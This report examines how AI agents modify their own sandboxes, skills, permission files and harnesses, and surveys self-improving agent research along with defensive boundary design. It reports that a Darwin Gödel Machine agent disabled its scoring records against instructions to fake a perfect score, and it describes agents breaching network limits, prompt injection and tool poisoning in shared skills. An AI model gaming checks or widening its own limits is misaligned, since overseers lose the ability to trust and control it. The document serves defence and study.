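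The persistence test is whether the change outlasts the session (one run of the agent on one task). A bad library affects only one task if the operator deletes the machine afterwards, but a change that stays can affect later tasks, other agents, and people who never saw the original request.

The permission test is whether the change alters what the agent may do next. Installing openpyxl makes Excel files easier to write, but it doesn't give the agent access to any new files or hosts. Removing `npm publish` from the list of commands that need approval gives the agent a new permission, even though the agent already knew how to run the command.

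The permission test is more urgent, because a file can leak even if the network is open for only a minute. The persistence test mostly shows how far a mistake can spread.

### Seven changes

| Change | Does it outlast the session? | Does it alter what the agent may do? |
|---|---|---|
| Test library | Only if the operator keeps the disk, or the agent adds it to the project's requirements | No |
| System package | Only if the operator keeps the disk | Not if something outside the machine enforces the limits |
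| Startup file | Only if the operator keeps the disk | Not by itself, but later commands may run with different settings |
| Project instruction file | Yes, in the repository | No, but it changes what later agents try to do |
| Skill | Yes, if it goes into the project or a shared store | No, but it gives later agents new instructions and code |
| Permission file | Usually | Yes |
| Network rule | Usually | Yes |

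Whether installing a system package lets an agent change its own limits depends on the design of the sandbox. The agent needs administrator rights to run `apt install`, and those rights usually cover everything on the machine, including any firewall the operator runs there. They don't cover a firewall that runs outside the machine.

The risk of startup files is easy to underestimate because they have ordinary uses, such as setting variables. They also run automatically, so the worm of May 2026 added itself to Claude Code's settings to survive a restart.

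The hardest case is the project instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, where a team tells agents how to build the project and what to avoid. Suppose it says "ask before adding a dependency" and an agent deletes that line. The harness still allows the same actions, so the change passes the permission test, but the next agent will probably stop asking. The line was only a request, so an operator who needs the rule enforced should put it in the harness. Teams should still review changes to the instruction file as they would review code.

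### What survives in Docker's and Anthropic's products

In Docker's sandboxes, what the agent installs or configures survives a restart but is deleted when the sandbox is removed. A project folder shared directly with the host remains on the host. If the agent altered a Git hook in that folder, the hook can later run on the developer's own computer, outside any sandbox. A user can avoid this by creating the sandbox without a shared folder, but the project files are then stored in the virtual machine and deleted with it.

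Docker leaves the user's personal agent settings and hooks, from folders such as `~/.claude`, on the host, so the agent can't edit them. But any restrictions the user wrote there don't apply inside the sandbox either. Settings in the project folder are available inside, and an agent working directly on that folder can write to its configuration files.

Anthropic's Managed Agents start each session in a fresh container, and Anthropic says sessions share no files even when they use the same environment. A library, startup file or altered setting therefore disappears with the session's container. The environment's definition persists, but the developer changes it from outside the sandbox. A bad change made by the agent can reach the next session only by another route, such as an attached repository or a memory store, so the operator has fewer places to check. But the agent also has to start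 each session without the tools it built in the last one.

### Skills that several agents share

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load when a task requires it. Skills are meant to carry what an agent learned in one session into the next, so they fail the persistence test.

Docker's *Share agent skills* describes an experimental store that holds skills for many sandboxes. Users fill it from Git repositories or from the skills already on their computer. Deleting a sandbox leaves the store intact, and new sandboxes that run a supported agent can read it by default. Skills imported from Claude Code, Codex and other agents go into the same store.

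Sandboxes normally can't write to the store, but the user can give one write access. That sandbox can then change the skills that every other participating sandbox loads, including those with read-only access. Suppose a developer lets one of twenty sandboxes edit skills. If a malicious issue leads the agent in that sandbox to add a bad instruction, the instruction can reach the other nineteen, whereas a bad package would have stayed in one sandbox. Docker warns about this risk and notes that an altered skill doesn't run on the host by itself.

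A user can opt a sandbox out with `--skills=off`. Docker applies this setting only when it creates a sandbox, so later changing the default to "off" protects new sandboxes, but existing ones stay connected until someone recreates them.

Skills also carry a different kind of attack from packages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including skills and MCP servers (the outside tools that agents connect to). Some attacks used prompt injection, and others used tool poisoning, which generally means hiding instructions in the description a tool gives the agent.

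| Among components that Ox flagged | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs at install or import | 16% | 0% |

Ox also found that 44% of the skills, presumably again only the flagged ones, contained instructions for the agent to send data out. Ox sells security products and decided for itself what to flag. The percentages describe components that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how likely a given skill is to be malicious.

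The pattern still shows which defences would miss these attacks. Blocking install scripts does nothing against a skill that consists of text. Hash checks don't help with a tool that runs on its publisher's own servers, as 67% of the MCP servers did, because the operator never receives the file. Comparing a release with an earlier one also fails when the first version was already malicious, which Ox says was true of 82%. A network allowlist does better because it blocks the agent from sending data to an unlisted host, even if the agent follows an instruction to do so.

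### Setting the limits from outside

The usual advice is to keep settings that control what the agent may do where the agent can't change them. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* explains that, for Docker's own agent program, the configuration folder is read-only inside the virtual machine so that nothing there can change which agent the user selected. The project folder stays writable. Network rules are also set outside the virtual machine, and an organization's rules override those on a developer's machine.

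After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI made it a goal to prevent workloads from modifying their own network boundaries or "creating new outbound network paths". The goal also covers any service that an agent or attacker has taken over.

Before the incident, OpenAI already intended to control the network separately from the container, in line with the advice, but the package mirror offered another path. Making the network rules read-only is therefore only part of an operator's job, which also includes finding out which other systems the agent can reach and what those systems can reach in turn.

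### The case for agents that rewrite themselves

Some researchers want agents to change themselves. They argue that a harness is only software, written by people who had to guess which tools a model would need. Since coding agents already improve other software, these researchers think they could improve their own harnesses too.

The best-known attempt comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the researchers tested each change instead:

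1. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a shell and a file editor.
2. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers that have few descendants so far.
3. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and edits its own code.
4. The new version takes a coding benchmark and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The model's weights never change. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on a subset of SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were mostly practical, such as replacing a piece of text in a file without rewriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the original run, the starting agent solved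 19.0% of problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The starting agent was deliberately bare, so much of the gain came from adding features that human developers had already built elsewhere. The improved agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that SWE-bench's team had checked.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to propose improvements. In one test, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Accuracy rose from 0 to 71% (95% interval 59% to 75%), compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. The zero is misleading because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. Grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems was a fairer test, since the system began with a good hand-built grader. It raised the grader's accuracy from 56.1% to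 60.1%.

The evidence is stronger that the improvement procedure itself improved. The researchers applied procedures that had evolved on paper-review and robotics tasks to mathematics grading, starting from the simple agent. Within 50 rounds, the evolved procedures raised the grader's score by a median of 62 percentage points, compared with a median gain of 0 for the original procedure.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places two other systems in the same line of research. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to develop based on how well a whole branch of descendants performs.

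### Tools written during the task

In *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with only a shell and writes extra tools for itself, as ordinary scripts, while it fixes a bug. In one case it had to work with files in MARC, a library catalogue format, so it wrote a program that displayed them in readable form. After every step, the agent receives a message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help.

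| Model | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | With self-written tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

All four models improved at little extra cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost rose from $0.56 to $0.68 per problem. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $22,000, according to Xia and colleagues, although the resulting agent can be reused. But the score of GPT-5-Nano, a weak model, fell from 44% to 14% on a sample of 50 problems because it often got stuck in a loop.

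It is less clear that the tools caused the improvement. On another test with 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tools, 64% when the prompt told it to write tools, and 76% when it also got the message after each step. Between the last two conditions, the number of tools per problem rose only from 2.9 to 3.3. Perhaps the message led to better tools, as Xia and colleagues believe, but pausing to think after each step may have helped by itself.

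Live-SWE-agent appeals to operators because it passes both tests. Its scripts can do only what the shell already allowed, and the system discards them after each task. Xia and colleagues would like to save useful scripts as skills for future tasks, but a saved script would fail the persistence test.

### What the researchers kept fixed

The researchers who gave agents the most freedom also kept some things out of their reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues let agents edit their own Python code but not the program that managed the archive of agent versions and chose which agent to develop next. The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and the archive recorded each version's origin. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour and didn't use the evolved agents for real development work.

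*Hyperagents* has the clearest list of what an agent could and couldn't change. The agent could rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and method of self-improvement. In the main experiments, it couldn't change the scoring program, the test data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or how the version to develop was chosen. The researchers say these limits were for safety, fair comparison and preventing cheating. The containers had no general internet access, but the agents could install Linux and Python packages through a mirror. So even an experiment about unlimited self-improvement restricted network access, while treating package installation as ordinary work.

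### The case against

The main objection is that the system running is no longer the one somebody reviewed. An operator tests an agent, decides which permissions it can handle, and deploys it. After ten self-edits, the agent has the same permissions, but the test results no longer describe it. A record of every edit helps only if someone reads it. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's workings too complex for people to understand, and *Hyperagents* adds that such systems might change faster than people can audit them.

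Supporters have a good answer to part of this, which is to let the agent rewrite itself only in a laboratory. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this and ended with one agent that someone could inspect, test and freeze. An operator could do the same, much as an operator can let a setup agent explore an empty machine and then save the result. That keeps most of the benefit, but the frozen agent no longer learns from its daily work.

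The other objection is that errors carry over. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways this can happen. The agent may adopt a tool that contains malicious code. It may drop a safety tool because versions of the agent without it score better. Or it may combine tools that are each safe alone into something dangerous.

A stored tool that was safe for its original task can also cause harm when the agent reuses it for another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes this in what it calls tool misevolution, in which an agent saves tools and later retrieves them for tasks that look similar. For example, a script written to empty a folder of test files would delete customer records if the agent reused it on the folder that holds them.

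Small risks add up when nobody undoes the mistakes. Suppose each self-edit has a 1% chance of removing a safety check, and no later edit restores it. After 80 edits, the chance that at least one check is gone is about 55%. The 1% is invented, but this accumulation of risk is why a reviewer who finds each edit acceptable might still reject their combined result.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that even a harmless-looking change to an agent's workflow, such as adding a step that combines several answers, may raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. It proposes scanning each new tool before the agent saves it, then having a second model check the tool whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. The check on reuse is more valuable because the scan happens before anyone knows where the tool will be used. But the check also slows every reuse, which weakens the reason for saving tools.

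There is also direct evidence of an agent defeating a check. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One version disabled the records that the scoring program relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers discovered this from the changes to the code, and found that such cheating was more common when agents could see how the scoring worked.

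### Anything inside the boundary, never the boundary

Many designs let an agent change anything inside the boundary but never the boundary itself. This rule gives sensible answers for most of the seven changes. An agent may install a test library or write itself a search tool without asking permission, but it may not change a network rule. The rule is harder to apply when the boundary depends on something inside it.

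Permission files are the most common example. The file that limits the agent may sit in the project the agent is supposed to edit. Making it read-only works until a developer asks the agent to add a package whose install script needs approval. It is better to let the agent propose a change to the file and have the harness keep using the old version until a person merges it. The same applies to network rules that a team keeps as code. Anthropic's example defines an environment in `environment.yaml`, which someone applies by running a command. If that file is in the agent's repository, whoever runs the command has to read the changes first.

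In the cheating agent's case, the scoring program was outside the boundary, but it relied on records that the agent's own code produced. An approval system has the same weakness if it trusts the agent's own log of what it installed. The package mirror or the harness should keep that log instead, so that the agent can't rewrite it.

Some changes an agent makes inside the boundary take effect outside it. For example, a Git hook can run later on the developer's laptop, and a shared skill can load in somebody else's sandbox. The rule permits both, so an operator also needs the persistence test. Anything that will leave the sandbox should go through review first, even if the agent was allowed to create it.

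There is also disagreement about how long the boundary should stay where it is. *Hyperagents* points out that every system has some fixed boundary, and aims to move its own outward until agents can change their execution environment and even their hardware. It already reports preliminary experiments in which agents modify how the system chooses versions to develop. The earlier team kept that part fixed because its computing budget was limited, so safety wasn't the only reason for the boundary, and the budget reason will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

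Zhang and colleagues mention that such systems could include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. An operator whose agent only installs packages can have something similar today if the network controls and the command that deletes the sandbox both run on a machine the agent can't reach.
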